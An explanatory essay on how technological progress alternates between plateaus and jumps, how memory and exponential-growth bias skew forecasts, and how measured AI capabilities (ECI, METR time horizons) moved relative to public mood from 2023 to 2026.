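The data also have gaps, and where a year is missing from a catalogue, two years of modest gains can look like one large jump. The frontier can only rise or stay level, so a chart of it looks like a staircase even without unusual bursts of progress. Some of the features, including memory clock speed, did improve gradually, and the output current of one type of voltage regulator hardly improved at all.

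M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether anyone could have predicted the advances. Their simple model used four facts about each feature's own history, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A larger model added 20 indicators, including competition between manufacturers, the spread of products below the frontier and recent advances in related features. Each model forecast one year at a time from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data.

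The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When its predicted chance of an advance was between 30% and 40%, an advance followed only 10% of the time.

Even the simple model did slightly worse than a constant forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.0980, compared with 0.1048 for the larger model (lower is better). Giving every feature an 11% chance every year would have scored about 0.0975. That forecast would have required knowing the average rate in advance, but the comparison still suggests that the timing of individual advances was close to unpredictable from these data. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices, sales or customers' plans, which might have helped.

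There was only weak evidence that long lulls led to longer ones. With each year since a feature's last advance, the odds of another fell by about 9%, the direction Yin and Wang's work would suggest. But the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed the overall rate of advances to differ between eight-year blocks. Perhaps some periods were better for electronics than others. This does not refute Yin and Wang, since the two studies measure time differently, but it is a reason not to turn their result directly into a rule about years.

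For the typical feature, only 1.46% of product records reached three-quarters of the frontier level. The gap between leading and middling products also widened for 179 of the 204 features. Someone who judged progress by ordinary components could therefore have missed an advance at the frontier, or mistaken the arrival of cheaper parts for a decline.

### Plateaus that lasted decades

AI Impacts, a research group, studies the history of other technologies for evidence about how AI might develop. Its *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 long series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors and the length of bridges. The series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

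| Measure | Start of plateau | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years |
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 | 30 years, to the end of the data |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 years |
| Greatest altitude reached by a person | 1970 | 53 years, to the end of the data |
| Brightest artificial light | 1976 | 19 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 years |

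These plateaus are far longer than the three-year pauses in chip density that Burg and Ausubel found. But the average of 21 years isn't an estimate of how long a typical lull lasts, because AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. The shortest on its list lasted five years, so the list leaves out the pauses of one or two years that matter most to someone forecasting next year. The series also came from a book about patterns of innovation and from an earlier search for sudden jumps, so they are not a random sample of technologies.

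Some of the plateaus also had little to do with what engineers could achieve. Apollo 13 set the altitude record on its way around the Moon in 1970, and the United States stopped sending people there after 1972. Several series went flat during the Second World War, when researchers had other priorities. Cheap fuel can remove the reason to build a more efficient tractor. In other cases, engineers may have reached a physical limit, or perfected one basic design and had to wait for a different one. These causes all look the same on a chart, but they have very different implications for how soon progress might resume.

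### Jumps worth a century of progress

A separate project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends and measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump arrived 95 years early.

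Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress, including the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress, so most progress came in other ways even in this sample.

The researchers had searched for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and they describe their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in general. Several of these trends turned out to be smooth. The strength of the best chess programs rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out. The total capacity of cables under the Atlantic also grew without a jump of ten years or more, despite the large swings in telecoms investment around 2000.

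To avoid this bias, Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big jump at some point. For technologies that ever have one, he put the chance at roughly 1% a year. The sample is much less biased, but the judgements are less rigorous, because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia article. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had big jumps, and had confirmed a jump in only three. Sempere himself estimated that about 10% of technologies have large, clear jumps.

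Steady progress can also produce a jump if the measure has a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year after year, but this did not affect the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger ship, so the record jumped in a single day after years of improvement. ChatGPT's release in 2022 similarly looked like a jump to most people because they could not see the earlier improvements.

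What happens after a jump is less clear. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives more examples, including the capacity of communication links, measured as bandwidth times distance, which doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. First versions of a technology are usually so poor that engineers can find many easy improvements.

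Korzekwa acknowledges that this evidence is weak. He drew on the same hand-picked cases and estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong. He also names computer hardware as a counterexample, because its long-run growth stayed remarkably smooth when the underlying technology changed.

Some jumps led to long pauses instead. The ancient Egyptians raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money, and nobody built a larger one for some forty years. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light about ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then the record did not change for 19 years.

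### Flat years in a random walk

Farmer and Lafond take a much simpler approach. In their study of the costs of 53 technologies, each year's change is the technology's average rate of improvement plus a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of performance in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly growth and $n_t$ is the shock, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $K$. The model has no breakthroughs, stages or plateaus.

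It still produces flat years. Suppose average log growth is 0.4, which means about 49% a year, and the standard deviation is 0.3. A year is flat or worse if its shock is at least 1.33 standard deviations below average, which happens about 9% of the time. If the years are independent, the chance that a decade contains at least one such year is

$$1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 0.62.$$

So a forecaster who is completely right about the long-run trend should still expect a flat year in most decades.

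The same calculation for five of the technologies uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and volatility.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Chance that cost does not fall in a given year | Chance of at least one such year in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 2% | 17% |
| Hard disks | 44% | 3% | 30% |
| Memory chips | 36% | 12% | 72% |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 16% | 82% |
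| Solar panels | 10% | 25% | 95% |

A technology can improve rapidly on average and still have flat years. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of anything else in this table, but it varied so much that sequencing should have more flat years than transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility rises with the rate of improvement across the whole sample. They don't know why, but they suggest that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations or that riskier investments may bring higher returns.

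In this model, a technology that falls below its trend line is not expected to catch up. After a flat year, the technology in the worked example is 33% below its old line, and the best forecast is that it will stay 33% below while growing at the usual rate. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest value gave better forecasts, especially for the next few years, than extending a straight line fitted to past data, which assumes the technology will return to the line. Online shopping's share of retail did return to its old line after 2020, so the rule for technology costs may not apply to adoption.

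Forecast errors grow as shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ years of data, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. For the same invented technology with ten years of data, the central forecast is that performance in three years will be 3.3 times today's. But about a third of the time, the result will be outside the range of 1.8 to 6 times today's performance.

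Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making more than 6,000 forecasts as if from many points in the past. The errors grew with time about as the theory predicted, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years and bad years tending to follow bad ones. In the version that best fits their forecast errors, the correlation between one year's growth and the next year's is about 0.45. With that correlation, a flat year in the worked example has about a 28% chance of being followed immediately by another, three times the usual rate. The chance that a decade contains any flat year drops from 62% to a little over half, because the bad years cluster.

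This looks like a milder version of Yin and Wang's finding that one lull predicts another, but some of it may come from how the data are compiled. An annual figure is often an average of prices over the year, and averaging alone can make neighbouring years look related. Farmer and Lafond's direct estimates for individual technologies also imply a weaker link. They found little sign of the extreme events that dominate Yin and Wang's waiting times, perhaps because an average cost changes whenever any producer improves, while a record changes only when someone beats it.

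Cost forecasts can count production instead of years, much as Yin and Wang count attempts. An experience curve assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on 51 products and technologies. The experience-curve forecasts were about as good as those from a plain exponential trend, even though they used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. For most products, total production grew so smoothly that counting units was almost the same as counting years. The choice between the two would matter more if production suddenly surged or stopped.

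Farmer and Lafond's sample probably understates long plateaus. They kept only technologies with a statistically significant improvement, and many of their data series cover only 15 to 20 years, too short to contain some of the plateaus on AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts' list has the opposite bias. Together, the two samples give a rough idea of how much one flat year should worry a forecaster.

AI Impacts' periods of progress lasted about 20 years on average, so suppose there is a 5% chance that a plateau begins in any given year. During a plateau, average growth is zero, and half of all years are flat or worse. With the old trend still in place, 9% are. After one flat year, the chance that a plateau has begun is

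$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23.$$

After a second flat year, the chance that a plateau began in the first rises to about 60% if the years are independent, but only to about 40% with Farmer and Lafond's stronger correlation. Both figures should be lower if plateaus are generally rarer than in AI Impacts' hand-picked series.

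## How memory of breakthrough years distorts forecasts

A forecaster who has a technology's full record can calculate its average growth and how much that growth varies from year to year. Most people rely on memory instead, and they recall 1999, 2007 or 2020 much more easily than 2003. If they treat the memorable years as typical, they will overestimate future progress. But people also tend to underestimate how quickly steady growth compounds, so an informal forecast could be too high or too low.

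### Why an unusual year can seem typical

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described availability, a common shortcut in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily they can think of examples. This mostly works, because we meet common things often and so remember them easily. Daniel Gilbert's *Once Bitten* (2006), a book chapter on memory, gives a case where it fails. Most people guess that more four-letter English words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter, because kite and kilt come to mind at once. More words have *k* in third place, but it is hard to search your memory by third letter.

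Unusual experiences are also easy to recall. Gilbert thinks this is why nearly everyone believes they pick the slowest queue at the supermarket, since people don't remember the queues that move at normal speed. Ordinary years of technological progress are similarly hard to remember. For example, home broadband spread quickly in 2003, but hardly anyone has a story about it.

Years that are easy to remember lead to bad forecasts only if people treat them as typical and expect their pace to continue. Someone wondering how different life will be in 2030 might remember the first smartphones, or offices emptying in 2020, and expect several changes of that size without consciously deciding that such years are common.

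*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal model of selective recall, in which people remember experiences that resemble the question, and these memories interfere with the recall of others. People therefore overestimate an unlikely event when the question brings it to mind, and neglect it otherwise. The same person could give quite different answers to "What will the next iPhone be?" and "What will change next year?"

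Selective recall can make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. After the dot-com crash, some people became too pessimistic about the internet because the collapse was the most memorable recent event. Opinion about AI could become too optimistic or too pessimistic for the same reason.

### Missed trains and winning teams

Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, tested whether atypical memories change forecasts, although the forecasts were about feelings. Jeremy Dean's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes one of their experiments, in which they randomly divided 62 subway passengers into three groups. One group described any occasion when they had missed a train, another the worst occasion, and the third any three occasions. The passengers rated how they had felt at the time, then predicted how they would feel if they missed a train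 that day.

Passengers who could describe any time they had missed a train remembered experiences just as unpleasant as those described by passengers asked for their worst. Passengers who described three occasions gave a milder mixture, so missing a train doesn't always feel equally bad.

Passengers who were free to describe any occasion expected to feel significantly worse than either of the other groups did. Those who described their worst occasion recalled equally bad experiences but made the mildest forecasts. Morewedge and colleagues' explanation is that people who know their example is extreme allow for it, while the others assume it is typical.

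The same thing happened with good memories. Jarrett (2005), in *Overestimating the impact of future events*, reports that sports fans asked to recall any win by their team remembered one as enjoyable as the best win other fans could name. They then made more extreme predictions about how a win that day would feel. In a further test, some people made extreme forecasts without being asked to recall anything, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the experimenter's question.

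The experiment with 62 passengers had only about 20 people in each group. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* treats the tendency to overestimate future emotions as robust, but mentions methodological problems in the research behind it. In *The Least Likely Act*, Morewedge and Todorov extended the idea from feelings to predictions of behaviour, which are closer to forecasts of events. None of these experiments asked anyone to forecast a technology, so applying their results to breakthrough years is an analogy.

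The awareness result also limits the analogy. Nearly everyone knows that 2020 was a strange year, so they resemble the passengers who had to describe their worst experience. If the analogy holds, selective recall should distort forecasts less when people are thinking of a specific famous year than when they have only a vague sense that technology transforms daily life every few years.

### Thomas Friedman's 2007

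In a November 2016 column excerpted in Political Wire's *It All Started In 2007* (2016), the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman traced much of modern life to technologies from around 2007. According to VentureBeat's *New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman tells us how to live in accelerated times*, he has called 2007 the biggest technological turning point since Gutenberg's printing press, and thinks that he and others overlooked it because the financial crisis followed in 2008.

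The ten items checked in the table come from the column, VentureBeat's account and a longer version of the list in Swarajya's *The brave new world*.

| Item | In 2007 | In other years |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Went on sale | App Store opened in 2008; most American adults had a smartphone by 2013 |
| Kindle | Went on sale | Amazon's e-books began to outsell its printed books in 2011 |
| Facebook | Grew quickly | Founded in 2004; opened to everyone in 2006; reached a billion users in 2012 |
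| Twitter | Took off | Launched in 2006 |
| Hadoop, software for handling very large datasets | Early adoption by companies | Began in 2006; version 1.0 in 2011 |
| Android | Google announced it | Google bought it in 2005; first phone in 2008 |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | Founders began work | Opened to the public in 2008 |
| Airbnb | Founders hosted their first guests | Website launched in 2008 |
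| IBM's Watson | In development | Won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 |
| Cheap DNA sequencing | About a tenth of the 2001 cost | Steepest fall began in 2008 |

Only the iPhone and the Kindle first went on sale in 2007. The other eight have a reasonable connection to the year, but the dates in the table run from 2004 to 2013. Many of the items became important to ordinary people only near the end of that period.

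Friedman dates events more carefully than people who retell his story. In the version published as Gulf News' *2007 innovations are behind today's events*, he writes "in and around 2007" and dates Twitter's creation and Facebook's opening to 2006. Advertising Week's *Fireside with the New York Times* moves Twitter's start and Google's 2006 purchase of YouTube to 2007. Survey researchers call a related error telescoping, in which people remember an event correctly but date it too close to the present. Once a year is famous, people may misdate neighbouring events to it, which makes it look busier than it was and the years on either side look emptier.

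One could easily write a similar list for 2008, with the App Store, the first Android phone, GitHub, Airbnb's website, Spotify and the sharp drop in sequencing costs. The late 2000s did bring an impressive cluster of launches, but the case for singling out one of those years is much weaker.

In an interview with McKinsey, Friedman describes progress as a series of steps. One step made it cheap and easy to connect to people. Another, around 2007, hid complexity, so that someone could order, direct and pay for a taxi by touching a phone. He describes uneven progress rather than steady exponential growth, and his account doesn't imply that another step is due soon. A reader who treats the pace of 2007 as normal goes beyond his argument.

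### A decade with two memorable years

An invented example shows how much the choice of years matters. Suppose a technology's performance goes through the following number of doublings in each of ten years:

$$0.2,\ 0.3,\ 2.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 2.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2$$

Performance doubles 7 times in total, a 128-fold increase. About two-thirds of those doublings happen in two years, and those are the years people will remember.

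A forecaster who takes those two years as typical will assume 2.3 doublings a year, or 23 in the next decade, which is more than eight million-fold growth. Another forecaster who looks up all ten years and uses the median, 0.3, will predict 3 doublings, or eightfold growth. If the next decade resembles the last, the first forecast will be about 65,000 times too high and the second 16 times too low. The average, 0.7 doublings a year, gives the right total.

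For a single year, though, the median is the better guide. Growth was between 0.2 and 0.5 doublings in eight of the ten years, and it was never close to 0.7. Someone who predicts 0.3 every year will seem accurate in most years but miss most of the decade's progress.

Forecasts over a few years are awkward in a different way. Suppose that each year has a one-in-five chance of being a big one, whatever happened the year before. The chance of three ordinary years in a row is

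$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51,$$

and in that case performance doesn't quite double. There is a 38% chance of exactly one big year, which would raise performance about 7.5-fold. The average number of doublings over three years is 2.1, or growth of 4.3-fold, but none of the likely outcomes is near that figure. A forecaster would do better to give the two main outcomes and their chances than one central number. If big years tend to cluster, as some of the evidence on records suggests, the chance of three quiet years in a row is higher.

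### Underestimating steady growth

People make the opposite mistake, forecasting too little growth, when they see the growth itself. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should reach 22,026. When the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people in 1975 to extend such a series by intuition, 90% gave less than half the correct figure.

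Their answers fitted a simple formula. If the latest value is $y_0$ and the true growth factor is $e^b$ a year, people's forecast for $t$ years ahead is roughly

$$\hat{y} = y_0\left(\alpha e^{\beta b}\right)^t.$$

An accurate forecast has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. For most people, $\beta$ was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while $\alpha$ varied from person to person. In the example, $b$ is 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ the forecast is $148 \times e$, or about 400, while the correct value is 55 times as large.

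Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that more data did not help. People do not seem to have trouble with extrapolation in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately and with little bias.

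Timmers and Wagenaar found that turning the series upside down did help. They showed students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the right forecast for five years later is 3. The students underestimated the rate of change much less than with growing series, and the best quarter of them were about right. The researchers connect this to Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 better than the same product written from 1 up to 8. In both cases the large numbers come early and put people in the right range. So availability may help make a famous year look typical, and may also help keep estimates close to the small numbers at the start of a growing series. A technology's falling price might also be easier to extrapolate than its rising performance per dollar, even when the two describe the same improvement.

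Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and criticises later researchers for citing it without checking. That is a good reason to distrust the study's exact numbers, but other experiments have found the same bias.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people misjudged exponential growth during a real epidemic. In late March 2020, Americans were asked to estimate how many COVID-19 cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose almost in a straight line. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Their high guesses for the early days show that they had noticed the epidemic.

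In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues briefly warned some participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a constant daily increase. The warning made their estimates curve upwards more, though still not enough.

In the last experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Fifteen days allows five doublings, or 32-fold growth. Some participants gave only a final figure, while others first estimated the number at four points along the way. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher. In both experiments, the people who got help also became more supportive of social distancing.

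Outside the laboratory, a low forecast isn't always a mistake, because someone who expects less than full compounding may be sensibly allowing for an S-curve. People who have learned to worry about exponential growth can also see it where it is absent. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* shows that a straight line fitted daily new illnesses before the lockdown much better than an exponential did, although German experts and journalists warned of exponential growth early in the pandemic.

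### When the two errors meet

Selective recall affects the growth rate a forecaster starts with, and exponential growth bias affects how they compound it. One person can easily make both errors. In the invented decade, someone who remembers 2.3 doublings a year but projects them with the typical $\beta$ of 0.2 will expect 4.6 doublings in ten years, or 24-fold growth. That is closer to the true 128-fold than either earlier forecast, but only because the two errors happen to partly offset each other. Someone who starts from the correct average and makes the same compounding error will expect only 2.6-fold growth.

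A spreadsheet prevents compounding errors but doesn't correct a wrong starting rate. Telecoms planners in the late 1990s knew how to compound growth, but they started from the wrong rate. Professional forecasts might therefore be more likely to overestimate growth and casual ones to underestimate it, though none of the experiments above compared the two.

Memory can also make the past seem smoother than it was. Two years after reading AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps, one reader remembered it as finding almost none, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception. On rereading it, the reader was surprised by how many the researchers had found and couldn't say where the wrong impression had come from.

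The experiments suggest some fairly easy corrections. Dean recommends recalling several past examples instead of one. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people who can't avoid an extreme memory recall it deliberately, so that they recognise it as extreme. For a technology, that means naming the year the forecast is based on, then looking up the same measure for the years on either side. The step-by-step method from the COVID-19 experiment also helps. Forecasters using it write down the expected level for each year instead of estimating only the last one.

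## Surges and pauses in AI up to 2026

People who doubt the current AI boom tend to remember the AI winters, two periods when funders lost faith in the field. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had promised machines with general intelligence within a generation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that they had delivered very little, and both Britain and the US defence research agency cut funding for AI. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as diagnosing infections. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter followed. Funding and reputation fell in both winters, but performance did not necessarily stall. During the second, the best chess programs improved steadily, and neural-network researchers worked out several of the methods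 behind today's systems.

Driverless cars also went through a surge and a pause. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and enthusiasm faded over the following years. Uber sold its driverless division, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI, and General Motors gave up on its Cruise taxis. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried on. Its weekly rides grew from about 10,000 in May 2023 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling roughly every six months. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American and Chinese cities, though still a very small part of all taxi travel. Zimmer's prediction was wrong by many years, but it would also have been a mistake to write the technology off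 in 2022, because its fastest growth came afterwards.

For language models since 2023, we can compare opinion with measurement more closely, because two organisations score new models on a common scale.

### How the two measures work

No single test suits both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. If it is hard enough to separate the recent ones, the older ones all score close to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by linking many tests through the models that took several of them. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assumes that the model's score on the test will be about

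$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half the marks. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Only differences between abilities matter, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models and does not convert directly into hours or money.

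METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

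$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $P$ the model's chance of success and $\beta$ how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is $h$, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take, and models usually finish much faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything an employee does in two hours. The people who set the human times were also new to each task, so their two hours are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project.

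A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%. The second figure is about eleven times shorter because the model's chance of success fell only gradually as tasks got longer.

### Excitement and growth out of step

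OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The frontier of AI capability hardly moved over the following year, even as rival chatbots appeared, office software gained AI features and researchers publicly warned about human extinction. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

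The table uses Epoch AI's scores as they stood in December 2025. Each period runs from one record-setting model to a later one.

| Period | Mood in the headlines | Best ECI score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Excitement after GPT-4 | 125.8 to 126.6 | 0.8 |
| February to December 2024 | Growing doubt, then reports of a wall | 126.6 to 142.3 | 20 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Optimism about reasoning models | 142.3 to 150.0 | 12 |
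| August to November 2025 | Disappointment with GPT-5 | 150.0 to 154.0 | 14 |

The table does not support the idea that public enthusiasm follows the pace of frontier AI progress. The frontier advanced least when the public was most excited, and fastest in the months that ended with talk of AI hitting a wall. Four periods are far too few to establish an inverse relationship, however, and headlines are a poor sample of opinion. The early scores are also rough, with Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-4 running from about 115 to 133.

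A likely reason is that people reacted to AI when it came into use. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so in 2023 the public and most rival companies were catching up with a model that already existed. During the pandemic, technology also spread suddenly some time after it had been developed.

### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading labs were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from their newest models. The reports concerned pre-training, which labs had scaled up by training larger models on more text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of this scaling had plateaued.

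OpenAI released the model at the centre of these reports in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.2 on the ECI, 11.4 points above GPT-4, which was almost two years older. That gain of 5.8 points a year is close to the long-run rate for models without reasoning training, so it was an exaggeration to say that even pre-training had "plateaued". But GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier.

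o1 was a reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train it to work through a problem in many written steps before replying. The first version, o1-preview, was already public in September 2024, two months before the reports. In Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the time horizons are about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. The reporters had good sources and described a real problem with one method. Readers who concluded that AI as a whole had stalled were wrong, because another method had already taken over. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves describes this case rather well, although it gave nobody the date.

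The mood then changed quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on difficult mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025. In April *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years.

### GPT-5 disappoints and Opus 4.5 impresses

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and many people found it an anticlimax. Within days, newspapers and magazines were asking whether AI had stopped getting better. The name invited comparison with GPT-4, and the gain over that model was large, at 24 ECI points against 7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so people who followed AI closely had already seen most of the improvement.

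METR's results at the time gave a mixed picture. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, listed horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes. One commenter called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter was right to doubt that curve, because when Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November with a record 50% horizon, its 80% horizon was just two minutes longer than GPT-5's.

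Opus 4.5 changed opinion anyway. Over the winter many programmers began giving it whole tasks, and people began to talk about acceleration instead of plateaus. This shift would not have been predictable from the model's ECI score of 149.9, which was level with GPT-5's and four points below that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. A model can evidently become much more useful to programmers without setting a record on an average of many tests.

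In January 2026 METR revised its measure. It expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected some that were confusing or easy to cheat on, and moved to different testing software. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, but Opus 4.5's by only 11%, from 289 to 320. The table shows the doubling time implied by each step, before and after the revision.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
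|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 204 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 days | 188 days |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

On the original tasks, GPT-5 appeared to be behind the trend and Opus 4.5 ahead of it. On the revised tasks, GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend and Opus 4.5 was behind it. The margins of error are wide enough that both models could lie on the same trend line (GPT-5's revised horizon could be anywhere from 117 to 480 minutes), so the sensible conclusion in both August and November 2025 would have been that nothing unusual had happened to the trend.

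### Did progress speed up?

Gains from one model to the next are too noisy to show whether the underlying rate of progress has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the longer record using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

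Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning no acceleration. Others curved gently upwards, changed slope at a single date, or grew exponentially. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve means that its growth rate grows exponentially.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit old data, so Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted the curve to the early models, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated these steps. It also tried four ways of choosing which models to count, because a year with many releases can otherwise look like a year of fast progress.

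Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so both the level and the trend changed. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained for. The series also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

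The evidence for some acceleration is therefore good, but the shape of that acceleration is still uncertain. Several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and they lead to very different forecasts. The cause is also uncertain, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, and the label "reasoning" covers both. An earlier Epoch AI analysis that looked for a single bend in the ECI placed it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The three measures that sped up also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

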